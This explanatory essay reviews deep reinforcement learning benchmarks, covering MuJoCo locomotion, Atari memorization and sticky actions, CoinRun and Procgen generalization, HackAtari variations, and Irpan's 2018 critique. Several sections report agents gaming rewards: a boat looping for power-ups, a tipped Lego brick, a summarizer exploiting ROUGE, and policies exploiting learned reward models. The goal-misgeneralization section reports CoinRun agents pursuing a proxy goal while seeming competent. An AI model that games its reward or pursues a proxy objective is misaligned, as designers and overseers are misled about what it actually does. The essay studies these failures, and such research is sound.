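A model of the dynamics helps on simulated robots too. Tassa, Erez and Todorov, in *Synthesis and Stabilization of Complex Behaviors through Online Trajectory Optimization* (2012), made a simulated humanoid with 16 joints get up from arbitrary poses on the ground without any training. Their controller used MuJoCo to plan the next half second of movement, applied the first command, observed the result and planned again. On an ordinary computer, the controller ran seven times slower than real time for the humanoid, but in real time for hopping and swimming.

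Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, thought these movements compared well with those of running robots that DeepMind had trained for about 6,400 processor-hours. He added that the comparison isn't fair, because the planner can try out movements in the simulator before choosing one, whereas the reinforcement learning algorithm has no model of the physics and can learn only from the results of its own actions. Tassa and colleagues estimated that planning for a robot of this kind takes about 4,000 evaluations of the physics at every control step, while a trained policy just computes a torque from the current observation.

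The tasks also differed, since Tassa and colleagues rewarded standing still rather than running. Their planner worked even though its model was imperfect, with softer contacts and longer time steps than the simulation it was controlling. Planning is therefore a serious alternative to reinforcement learning for someone who has a decent model of a robot. The result doesn't show how well reinforcement learning would do where no model exists.

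### Two versions of Hopper

Even if the MuJoCo tasks are easy, they might still rank algorithms correctly. *Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) checked this for Hopper, a task in both OpenAI Gym and the DeepMind Control Suite. Both versions run on MuJoCo and reward hopping forward, but in the DeepMind version the robot has an extra joint, the reward per step stays between 0 and 1, and a fall doesn't end the episode.

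With 30 seeds, SAC solved the Gym version of Hopper but struggled with DeepMind's. MBPO and ALM, two algorithms that learn a model of the environment, did as well as SAC or better in Gym but got no reward in the DeepMind version. Whether learning a model appears to help or ruin performance on Hopper therefore depends on which version a researcher uses.

Voelcker and colleagues suspected that the rule about falls explained the difference, so they removed it from the Gym version. MBPO then had trouble, but SAC and ALM scored about the same as before, so the rule explains only part of the difference. It had a clearer effect on DIAYN, an algorithm that looks for distinct "skills" without using a reward. DIAYN learned various ways of moving in the original Gym experiments, but in the DeepMind version, where a fallen robot can stay down, it learned to hold different poses.

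This comparison covers only one robot, Hopper, and the two versions differ in several ways at once. At least one model-based method, TD-MPC2, does well on the DeepMind task. But papers often present results on Hopper as evidence about legged robots, and this conclusion did not carry over from one version of Hopper to the other.

### Better algorithms, pixels and real robots

One reply to the critics is that algorithms have improved. SAC was new in 2018 and already far ahead on HalfCheetah. In *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023) compared SAC with a policy even simpler than the linear one, in which each joint follows a repeating wave and the robot ignores its sensors. An optimizer tunes about a dozen numbers, such as the size and timing of each joint's swing. Over five MuJoCo tasks and ten seeds, this policy outperformed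 ARS and DDPG and roughly matched PPO, but SAC did best.

They then trained both SAC and the waves in simulation for a cat-sized robot with springs in its legs. SAC was faster in simulation, at 0.81 metres per second against 0.55. On the real robot, SAC moved at 0.04 metres per second and the waves at 0.36, because SAC had learned rapid, jerky commands that the motors couldn't follow well. Raffin and colleagues deliberately left out the usual remedies, such as varying the simulated physics during training, so this doesn't show that deep reinforcement learning can't transfer to real robots. A robot controlled by the waves also can't react to a push, because it senses nothing.

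With those remedies, deep reinforcement learning now handles much harder tasks. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) describes training two simulated humanoid robots to follow changing speed commands over flat and rough ground. Faster versions of SAC and a related algorithm did this in 15 minutes and handled strong pushes every one to three seconds, which PPO had difficulty with. Success on this task means more than success at walking forward from a fixed pose, but a comparison with simple policies would be needed to show how much of it requires a deep network.

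Pixel inputs are harder for random search because they usually require a policy with many more weights. Bagnell and his co-authors (2018) calculated that randomizing actions should beat randomizing weights, as random search does, when the policy needs more weights than there are action values in an episode. An episode of HalfCheetah has 6,000 action values (six torques at each of 1,000 steps), and a linear policy has only about a hundred weights, so random search has a large advantage. It does not have that advantage with a network that needs hundreds of thousands of weights to interpret a screen.

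Random search can still work on pixels. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports matching A3C, a policy-gradient method, on most Atari games with three to ten times as much data. The method also trained neural networks on MuJoCo, where it needed up to ten times as much data as TRPO, so pixels are not the only reason it needs more data.

Simple search remains useful where gradients are awkward to use. *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion* (2026) uses ARS to train a model of a rat's nervous system, partly because some connections must keep a fixed sign and ARS can enforce this directly. Simple search can also still match more sophisticated methods. In *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2026), the established optimizer TuRBO ended up no better than random search at finding a Hopper policy.

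Many researchers still test new algorithms on the old tasks. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) uses HalfCheetah, Ant, Swimmer, Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid, and compares its algorithm mainly with three other deep reinforcement learning methods. *Where-to-Learn* (2026) uses four DeepMind Control tasks and four other locomotion tasks, and compares its method with two versions of PPO. *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* (2026) makes the old robots harder to control by varying their mass, friction, damping and motor strength, which is close to what Rajeswaran and colleagues recommended. *EVOM* (2026) uses a language model to design networks for PPO. It reports final results from three runs on only Ant and HalfCheetah, even though HalfCheetah gave an unrepresentative ranking in the 2017 experiments.

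## Atari and CoinRun: agents tested on the games they trained on

In supervised learning, researchers train a network on part of their labelled data and report its score on examples it has never seen. Atari researchers in the 2010s usually tested an agent on the same game they had trained it on. In Breakout, for example, the wall of bricks, the paddle and the physics were the same in training and testing. In supervised learning, the resulting score would count as a training score. It measures how well an agent plays a game it has practised for up to 200 million frames, or about 38 days of continuous play, but not how the agent would cope if the bricks changed colour.

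### A program that memorized joystick moves

The test also resembled the training far more closely than one game played by a person resembles the next. The Atari 2600 console had no source of randomness, and in almost all games the Arcade Learning Environment started every episode in the same state, so the same moves at the same moments always produced the same game.

In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) used an algorithm called the Brute to show how an agent can exploit an emulator that repeats itself exactly. The Brute stores the move sequences it has tried, and the rewards that followed, in a tree. It replays the best sequence found so far and occasionally inserts a random move to look for a better one. It can't recognize similar situations, so if a ball arrived one pixel further left than before, it would have no record to use. This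 hardly matters when the same moves always produce the same result. Some of the same researchers had earlier found that the Brute outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

Their remedy is *sticky actions*. At every frame, the environment may ignore the agent's chosen move $a_t$ and repeat the move it executed last:

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma \end{cases}$$

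Here $A_t$ is the move the game receives, and $\varsigma$ is the stickiness, which Machado and colleagues set to 0.25. At that setting, a new move takes effect a third of a frame late on average, and only one in 256 is late by four frames or more. An agent that reads the screen can correct for a delay at its next decision, but an agent replaying a memorized sequence can't. If the sequence includes 20 changes of direction that must each happen on an exact frame, the chance that all of them do is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%.

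Machado and colleagues trained the Brute and DQN for 50 million frames on five games, with and without sticky actions. The table gives the average scores over the last 100 episodes.

| Game | Brute | Brute, sticky | DQN | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
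| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

In the deterministic games, the Brute beat DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders. With sticky actions, the Brute's scores fell by at least 62%, and DQN outscored it on all five games. DQN's scores fell by at most 11%, and those of a simpler learning method, which used a linear function of hand-designed features, fell by at most 19%. DQN had therefore not been replaying a fixed sequence of actions, at least on these five games.

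Other teams had tried to discourage memorization by making the agent wait for a random number of frames at the start, or by starting it from a point in a human player's game. Machado and colleagues object that the game remains deterministic after the start, so methods like the Brute still do well. Replacing some of the agent's moves with random ones adds chance throughout the episode but can ruin a good policy. In Q\*bert, the character hops around a pyramid and can lose a life from one wrong hop near the edge. With sticky actions, the agent can usually cancel a hop before the character reaches the edge.

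Sticky actions became a standard setting for Atari, but they don't provide a separate test. Machado and colleagues recommend reporting the average score over the last episodes of training, which suits their aim of measuring agents that keep learning. They also recommend tuning hyperparameters on a few games and reporting results on the others, which some teams had not done.

### Mazes with random rewards

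A network can memorize without storing a sequence of moves. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) tested this with small mazes in which an agent collects good objects and avoids bad ones. The best possible score in every maze is 2.1. A program generates each maze from a number, so the researchers could make as many as they wanted and keep some for testing. They trained agents with A3C and reported averages for the three agents with the best training scores.

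| Training mazes | Score on training mazes | Score on new mazes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

The training score is perfect in every row, so it doesn't distinguish agents that can solve new mazes from agents that can't.

To measure how much the networks could memorize, Zhang and colleagues then made the rewards arbitrary. Each object in a training maze had a 50% chance of having its value flipped between good and bad, and the values stayed the same every time that maze was used. An object's appearance no longer predicted its value, so the agent had to memorize each maze separately. Agents still scored 2.1 with 100 training mazes, 2.0 with 1,000 and 1.2 with 10,000. On new mazes with ordinary rewards, the same agents scored below zero.

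Sticky actions didn't expose this kind of memorization. When Zhang and colleagues retested the agents on their training mazes with sticky actions, random starting squares or both, even agents that failed on new mazes still scored well. A repeated step only moves the agent to a nearby square, and the network can usually continue from there. Training with random starts and sticky actions helped a little on new mazes, but the agents could still fit random rewards almost perfectly. DQN's good scores with sticky actions therefore rule out the Brute's strategy, but DQN may still have memorized what to do at each point in a familiar game.

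Training scores can also hide differences between methods. Zhang and colleagues compared a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, with a fully connected one, which doesn't. After training on 1,000 ordinary mazes, both scored 2.1 on those mazes, but on new mazes the convolutional network scored 2.0 and the fully connected one scored 1.6.

### New levels in CoinRun

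Zhang and colleagues chose mazes because they could control every detail. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) also separated training levels from test levels, but in a game closer to a commercial video game. It introduced CoinRun, in which a character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right. The coin gives the only reward. An episode ends when the character reaches the coin, dies by touching an obstacle or monster, or has taken 1,000 steps.

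A program builds each CoinRun level from one of about four billion seeds. Cobbe and colleagues used PPO to train agents on sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels. They trained another agent on an unlimited supply, and it encountered about two million different levels. Every agent trained for 256 million steps and was then tested on new levels without further learning. An agent's *generalization gap* is the share of training levels it solves minus the share of new levels it solves.

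The table shows averages over five runs for two networks. The smaller one has three convolutional layers and comes from the original DQN work on Atari. The deeper one comes from IMPALA, a system for training on many machines at once. The gaps are calculated from unrounded scores.

| Training levels | Small: training | Small: new | Gap | Deeper: training | Deeper: new | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
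| 100 | 99.5% | 66.8% | 32.7 | 99.4% | 66.6% | 32.8 |
| 500 | 97.9% | 70.5% | 27.3 | 99.2% | 80.3% | 18.9 |
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 72.5% | 23.2 | 97.7% | 84.8% | 12.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2% | 78.4% | 11.8 | 97.7% | 95.9% | 1.8 |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 84.0% | 4.9 | 98.1% | 97.3% | 0.8 |
| 16,000 | 89.2% | 87.6% | 1.7 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 0.3 |
| Unlimited | 90.9% | 90.0% | 0.8 | 98.1% | 98.3% | −0.2 |

The small-network agent with the best training score, 99.5%, did worst on new levels. It still solved two thirds of them, but that is less impressive than it sounds because CoinRun levels vary widely in difficulty.

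The number of training levels needed to close the gap depends on the network and the game. With the deeper network, the gap at 8,000 levels is so small that it could be due to chance. The small network still has a gap of 1.7 points at 16,000 levels, more than three times the gap's standard error. In a maze game that requires memory, agents trained on 16,000 levels solved 99.2% of those levels and 87.5% of new ones, and the gap closed only at 128,000 levels.

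In a harder version of CoinRun with coins scattered over many platforms, the average training score rose from 10.4 with 1,600 training levels to 15.2 with 409,600, whereas in supervised learning a larger training set is usually harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the easier levels in a large set teach skills that help with the difficult ones.

They also tried standard remedies for overfitting from supervised learning, using 500 training levels. The gap narrowed when they penalized large weights, randomly switched off parts of the network, covered patches of the screen with random colours, or used batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network. Making the agent's moves more random helped more than any of these. This is compatible with the maze results, in which randomness improved test scores somewhat but did not prevent memorization.

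Deep reinforcement learning papers had rarely used such remedies. Cobbe and colleagues think this is because they bring no visible benefit when the training and test levels are the same. If so, the design of the benchmarks influenced which techniques researchers considered worth using.

### Sixteen games and one fixed sequence of levels

CoinRun became the first of 16 games in the Procgen benchmark. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues designed Procgen to combine Atari's variety with an unlimited supply of levels, and describe it in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). In each game, they trained PPO agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. The agents strongly overfitted the small sets in almost every game, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization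 in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports a similar pattern in simulated control tasks, where agents generalized better once the training data were varied enough.

One of the Procgen experiments approximates Atari training. In each game, agents played the same sequence of levels in the same order, starting from the first level and continuing until they failed. The sequence had no end, but agents rarely got past the twentieth level. In most games, they became competent on the first several levels, and the training curves looked like steady progress. Cobbe and colleagues then tested them on levels in random order and found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

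That result shows that an agent's score can rise in a repeating game even when the agent has almost no general skill. It doesn't prove that Atari agents had learned equally little, because a fixed sequence of Procgen levels only approximates an Atari game, and some Atari games vary more within an episode than others.

For everyday use, Cobbe and colleagues recommend training on 500 levels and testing on new ones. A 200-million-step run takes about 24 hours on a graphics processor, so repeating the full range of training sets for every new method would take too much computing time. They also warn against judging a method only by the gap between its scores on training levels and new ones. In some games the gap was small only because the agent played badly on both.

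Larger networks learned faster and generalized better. The small network that had worked for years on Atari, where the games repeat, almost completely failed to learn games that change from one play to the next.

### A coin in a different place

An agent that collects the coin in 98% of new CoinRun levels may only have learned to run to the right-hand end, where the coin always is in ordinary levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents on ordinary levels, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still avoided obstacles and monsters competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

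A standard held-out test could not have revealed this, because the training and test levels come from the same generator, which always puts the coin at the end. An agent that seeks the coin and one that just runs right would receive the same reward on every training and test level. Testing on a million more levels, or training a hundred more agents, would narrow the confidence interval around the score, but the researcher still couldn't tell which kind of agent had been trained. To find out, the researcher would need levels on which the two behaviours earn different rewards, and would have to think of the alternative behaviour before building them.

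Langosco and colleagues use the term *goal misgeneralization* for this failure, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but appears to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. They contrast it with a capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or dies. It also differs from reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward in a way the designer did not intend. The CoinRun agent misses a reward that correctly describes what its designers wanted.

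Scores on the moved-coin levels are easy to misread because a character crossing the level often runs into the coin without seeking it. In a follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the moved coin 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The trained agent didn't seek out the coin and continued past it, and its small advantage may only reflect greater skill at staying alive. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed the coin slightly less often than an agent would miss an invisible one, so the coin may have had some influence on them.

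Varying the coin's position during training largely solved the problem. Placing it randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agents seek it far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicates the original failure and also reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere. The 100,000 levels in the follow-up paper varied the layout but never the coin's position, so training on many levels doesn't prevent this failure if they all share the feature that matters.

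An agent that runs right may have learned to move right, or to head for the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. But its value network predicted the most future reward just before the wall, and over 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to the predictions. The policy and the value network had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

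The team found similar failures in other games:

- Agents that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.
- Agents that had trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.
- In a maze where only opening chests earned reward, and where keys had been scarce in training, agents collected every key before opening the last chests, even when half the keys were useless.

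The yellow gem differs from the other two cases because the training reward is equally consistent with "go to yellow things" and "go to lines", and only the designer knows which goal was intended.

It is debatable whether a network that runs right has a goal or just a habit. Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test of whether a policy's path is better explained by treating the policy as an agent pursuing some reward or as a device with fixed responses to each situation. By their definition, a policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward is low and its path is more probable under the agent explanation. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability above 99.9% that a policy heading for the goal's old location was an agent, and about 7% for one that got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so they didn't apply it to CoinRun, where saying that the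 network has a goal is a matter of judgement.

They chose the topic because it bears on the safety of much more capable systems. An incompetent agent can cause accidents, but an agent that competently pursues the wrong objective could do far more damage. CoinRun shows that an agent trained with a correct reward can get a good test score without learning the intended objective, but not how often this happens in systems with more varied training.

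### Easier versions of Atari games

Deep reinforcement learning agents had long surpassed the human reference scores on the standard Atari games when *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai et al., 2025) tested whether such agents could play slightly different versions. Earlier researchers had mostly tried harder versions, on which people also do worse. Blüml and colleagues mostly made the games easier, so that added difficulty could not explain a drop in performance.

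The source code of Atari games is proprietary, so the HackAtari software changes values in the console's memory while a game runs. It offers over 200 variations. In Freeway, where a chicken must cross a busy road, one variation stops all the cars. Another removes the monkeys and falling coconuts from Kangaroo, and a third moves the shields in Space Invaders by one or three pixels, a shift players often don't notice.

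The Pong variation targets a known shortcut. The opponent's paddle normally follows the ball, so its height is a good clue to the ball's height. Previous work had found that agents rely on this clue and play worse when the opponent disappears or behaves differently. In the HackAtari version, the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent, so the agent has to watch the ball itself, as a person would.

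Blüml and colleagues tested DQN, three of its successors, PPO and IMPALA on 17 games and about 30 variations. The agents had trained on the original games for 200 million frames, with the usual sticky-action probability of 25%. Each agent's combined score dropped significantly on the variations.

For comparison, the researchers recruited people online to play 15 of the games, with one variation each. The paper gives the number of participants as 128 in one place and 134 in another, with at least eight per game. Each person practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and the variation for another 15. Scores rose on 13 of the 15 variations, mostly by a lot. They fell slightly on Bank Heist, where the variation added higher rewards and police cars in constant pursuit, and more clearly on Ms. Pac-Man, where it added a new maze.

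Each agent's drop is measured as a share of its lead over random play, so −50% means the agent lost half its lead and −100% means it played no better than random. IMPALA lost more than half its lead on 10 of the 15 games, and the other agents that learn from pixels did even worse. Agents that receive a list of objects and their positions instead of pixels coped well with colour changes, but most gameplay changes still hurt them. The most robust of these agents, SCoBots, which uses decision trees, lost less than 30% of its lead on nine games.

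The comparison between people and agents has several weaknesses. Blüml and colleagues chose the 15 variations partly because most agents did badly on them, so the drops are larger than a random selection would give. People played the variation last and could learn from 15 minutes of play, while the agents' networks were frozen, so some of the human improvement comes from practice. These weaknesses don't explain why an agent with 38 days of experience gets worse when its task becomes easier.

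The researchers conclude that the agents had learned "misaligned" policies, which choose the right actions for the wrong reasons. A drop in score alone doesn't establish this, because a network that has only seen moving cars may respond erratically to stationary ones. In Langosco and colleagues' terms, that would be a failure of capability, not evidence of a wrong objective. The evidence is stronger for Pong, because researchers had identified the misleading clue and could remove it.

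The title is also broader than what the experiment tested. A footnote defines "intelligence" as the ability to adapt to structural simplifications of a task. Despite its losses, IMPALA still averaged above the expert human reference on the variations.

Blüml and colleagues suggest that IMPALA's robustness may come from its training method, but also that architecture matters more than the algorithm. This is hard to check because their descriptions of the networks conflict. In the main text, they write that every pixel-based agent except IMPALA used the small DQN network, but in the appendix they list an IMPALA-style encoder for PPO. If the appendix is right, PPO's larger drops are harder to attribute to a small network.

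### When a specialist is enough

A defender of the Atari results can reply that an agent trained to play Breakout only has to play Breakout. People specialize too, and Zhang and colleagues compare memorized policies to the "muscle memories" that let people act without thinking. In their example, an experienced cyclist can take months to master a bicycle whose front wheel turns left when the rider turns the handlebar right. But people notice that the old habit has failed and start to relearn, whereas a trained network usually continues with the same policy.

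The defence holds for a claim about one agent in fixed conditions, such as a controller that will stay on the same machine with the same loads. But even fixed conditions may include situations the test doesn't cover. The rules of Go never change, for example, yet researchers have found opponents that beat very strong Go programs by steering them into unfamiliar positions.

It also holds for many claims about learning methods. A method that can learn dozens of Atari games from scratch is general in one sense, even if every agent it produces is a narrow specialist. To support such a claim, researchers need to test the method on games they didn't use to tune it, which is why Machado and colleagues wanted separate games for choosing hyperparameters. Researchers don't need to show that the Breakout agent can handle new bricks.

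However, the ranking of methods on games that repeat may not hold on games that change. The two networks that tied on Zhang and colleagues' training mazes scored differently on new mazes, and the small Atari network fell far behind on Procgen. Atari tables don't compare how methods perform in new environments, so a researcher can't rely on them to choose a method for a robot that will work in many different homes.

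The defence fails when a paper describes in more general terms what an agent has learned. Blüml and colleagues point out that the 2015 paper that introduced DQN's Atari results described the task as using sensory input to "generalize past experience to new situations". A score from the training game doesn't measure that ability. To support a claim that an agent can play platform games, a researcher needs to test it on unfamiliar levels, and to support a claim that it seeks coins, the researcher needs to test it on levels where the coin is in unfamiliar places.

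## "Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet": a practitioner's complaints of 2018 and what became of them

In February 2018, Alex Irpan, who worked on robot learning at Google Brain, published a long blog post called *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*. It described several problems, including agents that fail outside their training game. Irpan wrote that when people asked whether reinforcement learning could solve their problem, he told them it couldn't, and that he thought this was right at least 70% of the time. The post drew 145,502 views in six months, according to his *Three Years Later* (2018), while none of his other posts that year reached 4,000.

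The 70% figure is Irpan's impression rather than a measurement. Most of his examples come from Berkeley, Google Brain, DeepMind and OpenAI, whose work he knew best, and he usually chose papers for their failures and left out what went well. The essay therefore shows what kinds of trouble capable researchers ran into, but not how often. It also claims less than its title suggests. Irpan was criticizing deep reinforcement learning as people practised it then, but he believed it could work and wanted more people to join the field.

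### Eighty-three hours of play

Irpan first complained about how much experience agents need. Rainbow, an improved DQN, reached a median human-normalized score of 100% over 57 Atari games after about 18 million frames per game. At 60 frames per second, that is 83 hours of play for games that most people pick up in a few minutes. It was still a great improvement, since the previous record holder had needed 70 million frames and the original DQN hadn't reached 100% after 200 million.

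The complaint about sample inefficiency is now the most outdated. The Atari 100k benchmark allows 114 minutes of play per game, less than a fortieth of Rainbow's 83 hours. In 2021, EfficientZero passed the human median on the benchmark's 26 games within that limit. The five-network version of BBF that Feigenbaum and colleagues tested in 2026 reached an interquartile mean of 0.96, just short of the human reference.

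The comparison somewhat favors the newer agents. Kaiser and colleagues chose the 26 games from those in which earlier methods could make some progress, whereas Rainbow's median covers all 57. The newer agents also do much more computation for each frame of play. Using more computation to reduce the experience needed makes sense on a physical robot, where experience is slow to collect and things break, but it makes little sense for a game that takes little compute to run.

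EfficientZero plans its moves with a model of the game that it learns from its own play. Irpan had hoped for progress on learned models, since a good one lets a program generate extra experience and may transfer to new tasks. In 2018 he summarized the field as "Everyone wants to do it, not many people know how." More people now know how to use learned models. DreamerV3, which trains its policy on episodes generated by a learned model, has collected diamonds in Minecraft without human demonstrations, and its developers used one set of hyperparameters for more than 150 tasks. But BBF gets its Atari scores without planning in a model, and learned models still fail in ways that are hard to predict, as the results on the two versions of Hopper showed.

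### A boat, a brick and a cheetah

One of Irpan's examples of a bad reward comes from OpenAI. In a boat-racing game, the agent received points for hitting checkpoints and for collecting power-ups, which were meant to help it finish sooner. It could score more by collecting power-ups repeatedly than by finishing the race, so it learned to do that instead. Rewarding the agent only for finishing within a set time would prevent this, but an agent that starts with random moves may never finish, and then it has nothing to learn from. Designers therefore add smaller rewards along the way, which is known as *reward shaping*, and each one may reward the wrong behavior.

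In one robot-arm experiment, a small mistake in the reward led to the wrong behavior. The arm had to pick up a red Lego brick and stack it on a blue one, and for the lifting stage the reward depended on the height of the red brick's bottom face. One policy learned to tip the brick over, which also raises that face. At Salesforce, researchers trained a text summarizer to maximize ROUGE, an automatic measure of overlap with a reference summary. It got the highest ROUGE score of their models but wrote broken fragments, so they used a different model. Irpan also repeats stories from colleagues, such as one about a simulated hand that threw the hammer at the nail, and acknowledges that these are secondhand.

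The simulated cheetah that ran on its back needed better exploration, rather than a better reward like the boat. It was rewarded for forward speed, which is reasonable for a running task. Irpan guesses that random exploration led it to fall forward, which earned more reward than standing still, and that training reinforced this until it fell every time. It then probably learned to add a backflip with one hard push, and from there sliding along upside down was easier to learn than getting up and running. This is a poor *local optimum*, a policy that no small change improves although much better ones exist. Irpan considers such cases far more common than reward hacking.

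He hoped that programs could learn rewards from human ratings instead of relying on hand-written formulas. They now do so on a large scale through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second network learns to predict people's preferences and supplies the reward. Interconnects' *An unexpected RL renaissance* credits RLHF with making ChatGPT possible. Reward design is still difficult. In a late 2024 interview with the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, Finbarr Timbers, formerly of DeepMind, said of reward modelling that "we're terrible at it" and called it the major bottleneck. A learned reward has errors that a policy can learn to exploit. Timbers suspects that this spoiled the first release of Llama 2, a language model from Meta.

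### Seven pendulums out of ten

One of Irpan's first tasks at Google Brain was to implement an algorithm called Normalized Advantage Function from its paper. He expected this to take two or three weeks, because he had done some deep reinforcement learning before and the paper's first author, an intern at Brain, could answer his questions. It took six weeks because of several bugs. After fixing them, he trained ten agents on the pendulum task with different random seeds. Seven learned it and three didn't, and he wrote that a 30% failure rate "counts as working."

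A failure rate like that also explains why the bugs took so long to find. When a run does no better than random, the cause may be a bug, a bad hyperparameter or an unlucky seed. If correct code fails 30% of the time, it will fail twice in a row 9% of the time, so two failures don't prove there is a bug. It will fail four times in a row only 0.8% of the time, but checking for that takes four training runs for each suspected bug.

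Ten runs are too few to estimate a failure rate precisely. With three failures in ten, the 95% confidence interval extends from about 7% to 65%. But other people had similar experiences. Irpan quotes a Hacker News comment by Andrej Karpathy, then at OpenAI, who wrote that supervised learning "wants to work", whereas "RL must be forced to work". Karpathy had spent about six weeks getting a policy-gradient program to work half the time on a range of problems, with a GPU cluster and experienced friends to help.

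Karpathy added that network designs that work in supervised learning, including very deep networks and batch normalization, did not help in reinforcement learning. That part was too pessimistic, since a deeper network and batch normalization both helped in the CoinRun experiments of 2018.

Two years after Irpan's essay, Chen Tessler of the Technion in Israel replied with *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works*. He argued that newer algorithms had tackled most of Irpan's problems, and pointed to methods that learn from less experience, from stored data or from human preferences. He acknowledged that everyone sets a different threshold for "works". His own was that training succeeds consistently, not just with lucky seeds, and he thought better algorithms and heavily parallel training had met it.

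Tessler cites references for this but gives no failure rates. Tanaka and Mahmood did 100 runs per task, and about 30% of their PPO runs on the pendulum still failed in 2026, which is evidence against his claim. They used a different algorithm from Irpan's, so the match with his percentage is a coincidence, but the problem is the same. Tessler's claim holds better for tasks where people have since found reliable settings.

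Finding those settings is still work, as Tessler's own experiments show. TD3, a successor to DDPG, had reportedly failed on Humanoid, but with a little tuning he got scores competitive with the best newer methods. He concludes that nobody could tell whether the newer algorithms were really better or their developers had just tuned more. He also varied the discount factor $\gamma$, which determines roughly how many steps ahead the agent plans:

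$$T_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

The usual discount factor of 0.99 gives a horizon of 100 steps. This worked best for TD3 on Hopper, because a shorter horizon didn't look far enough ahead for the task and a longer one made training unstable. Swimmer needed a longer horizon. *The Trouble With Reinforcement Learning*, by a practitioner who has applied reinforcement learning to cars, helicopters and robot snakes, estimates that bad hyperparameters may make supervised training 3 or 10 times slower, and reinforcement learning 100 times slower, if it converges at all.

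### When it does work

Irpan also looked for what the successes had in common. None of these conditions is strictly necessary, but each makes learning easier:

- The program can generate almost unlimited experience, as in Atari, Go or a simulator.
- The researchers begin with a simplified problem. OpenAI's early bot for the battle game Dota 2 played only the opening phase, one against one, with a single character and a fixed list of purchases.
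- The agent can play both sides of a competitive game, so its opponent improves at the same pace.
- The reward is clean, such as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and offers nothing to exploit.
- If the reward needs shaping, it is at least rich. A fighting-game bot, for example, can receive reward for every hit it lands, so little time passes between an action and its consequence.

The big game-playing results of the next year fit this list. OpenAI's team of Dota 2 agents beat the reigning world champions 2–0 in 2019, with a pool of 17 characters instead of the full roster. In January 2019 DeepMind announced that its AlphaStar had beaten professionals at the strategy game StarCraft II, on one map and with one pairing of the game's races. Irpan had predicted in 2016 that this would take five to ten years, and it took just under three. Writing about AlphaStar, he observed that large projects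 seem either to fail completely or to become very good once they have enough computing power. AlphaStar needed almost three years of research to beat its first professional and only seven more days of training to beat another. But laboratories have little reason to publicize a project that stalls halfway, so the apparent lack of middling results may be partly due to what gets published.

Near the end of the essay, Irpan concedes that poor reproducibility sometimes doesn't matter. His example is a finance company that trains a trading agent with three seeds and tests all three on the live market. One earns 2% less than the existing system, one earns the same and one earns 2% more. The company deploys the third, and it doesn't matter that the other two brought no gain or that the agent would fail in other countries' markets, where nobody will use it.

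This is sound for a claim about one agent, provided that the 2% is real. The agent may have come out best by luck, so the company should test it again on new trades. The concession also applies only while the company uses that agent. When the market changes and the company has to retrain, it draws new seeds, and the old result is little help in predicting how the next agents will perform.

Few companies were in this position in 2018. The best examples Irpan could find were two Google projects, one to reduce the power consumption of data centres and one to design image-recognition networks automatically. *Why does reinforcement learning not work (for you)?*, an undated post by Mannor on the Technion group's website, is more pessimistic than Tessler's on the same site. Mannor saw no sign that pessimists were wrong to think reinforcement learning works only with huge amounts of data and on problems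 where it can overfit the test. He argues that engineers need systems that can explain their decisions, cope with changed conditions, recognize when they are performing badly and keep working when other components change. In his view, work on games advances only the ability to benefit from more data and computing power.

A real-world system built on a relative of DQN did exist for a while, though Mannor had found it hard to imagine one built on DQN. In 2020, researchers at Google and Loon, Alphabet's balloon-internet company, reported that a controller trained this way in simulation kept balloons near their targets better than Loon's earlier controller did in a 39-day test over the Pacific. Alphabet closed Loon the following year for commercial reasons. The project met two of Irpan's conditions, because simulated winds gave the agent plenty of experience and the distance to the target made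 a natural reward.

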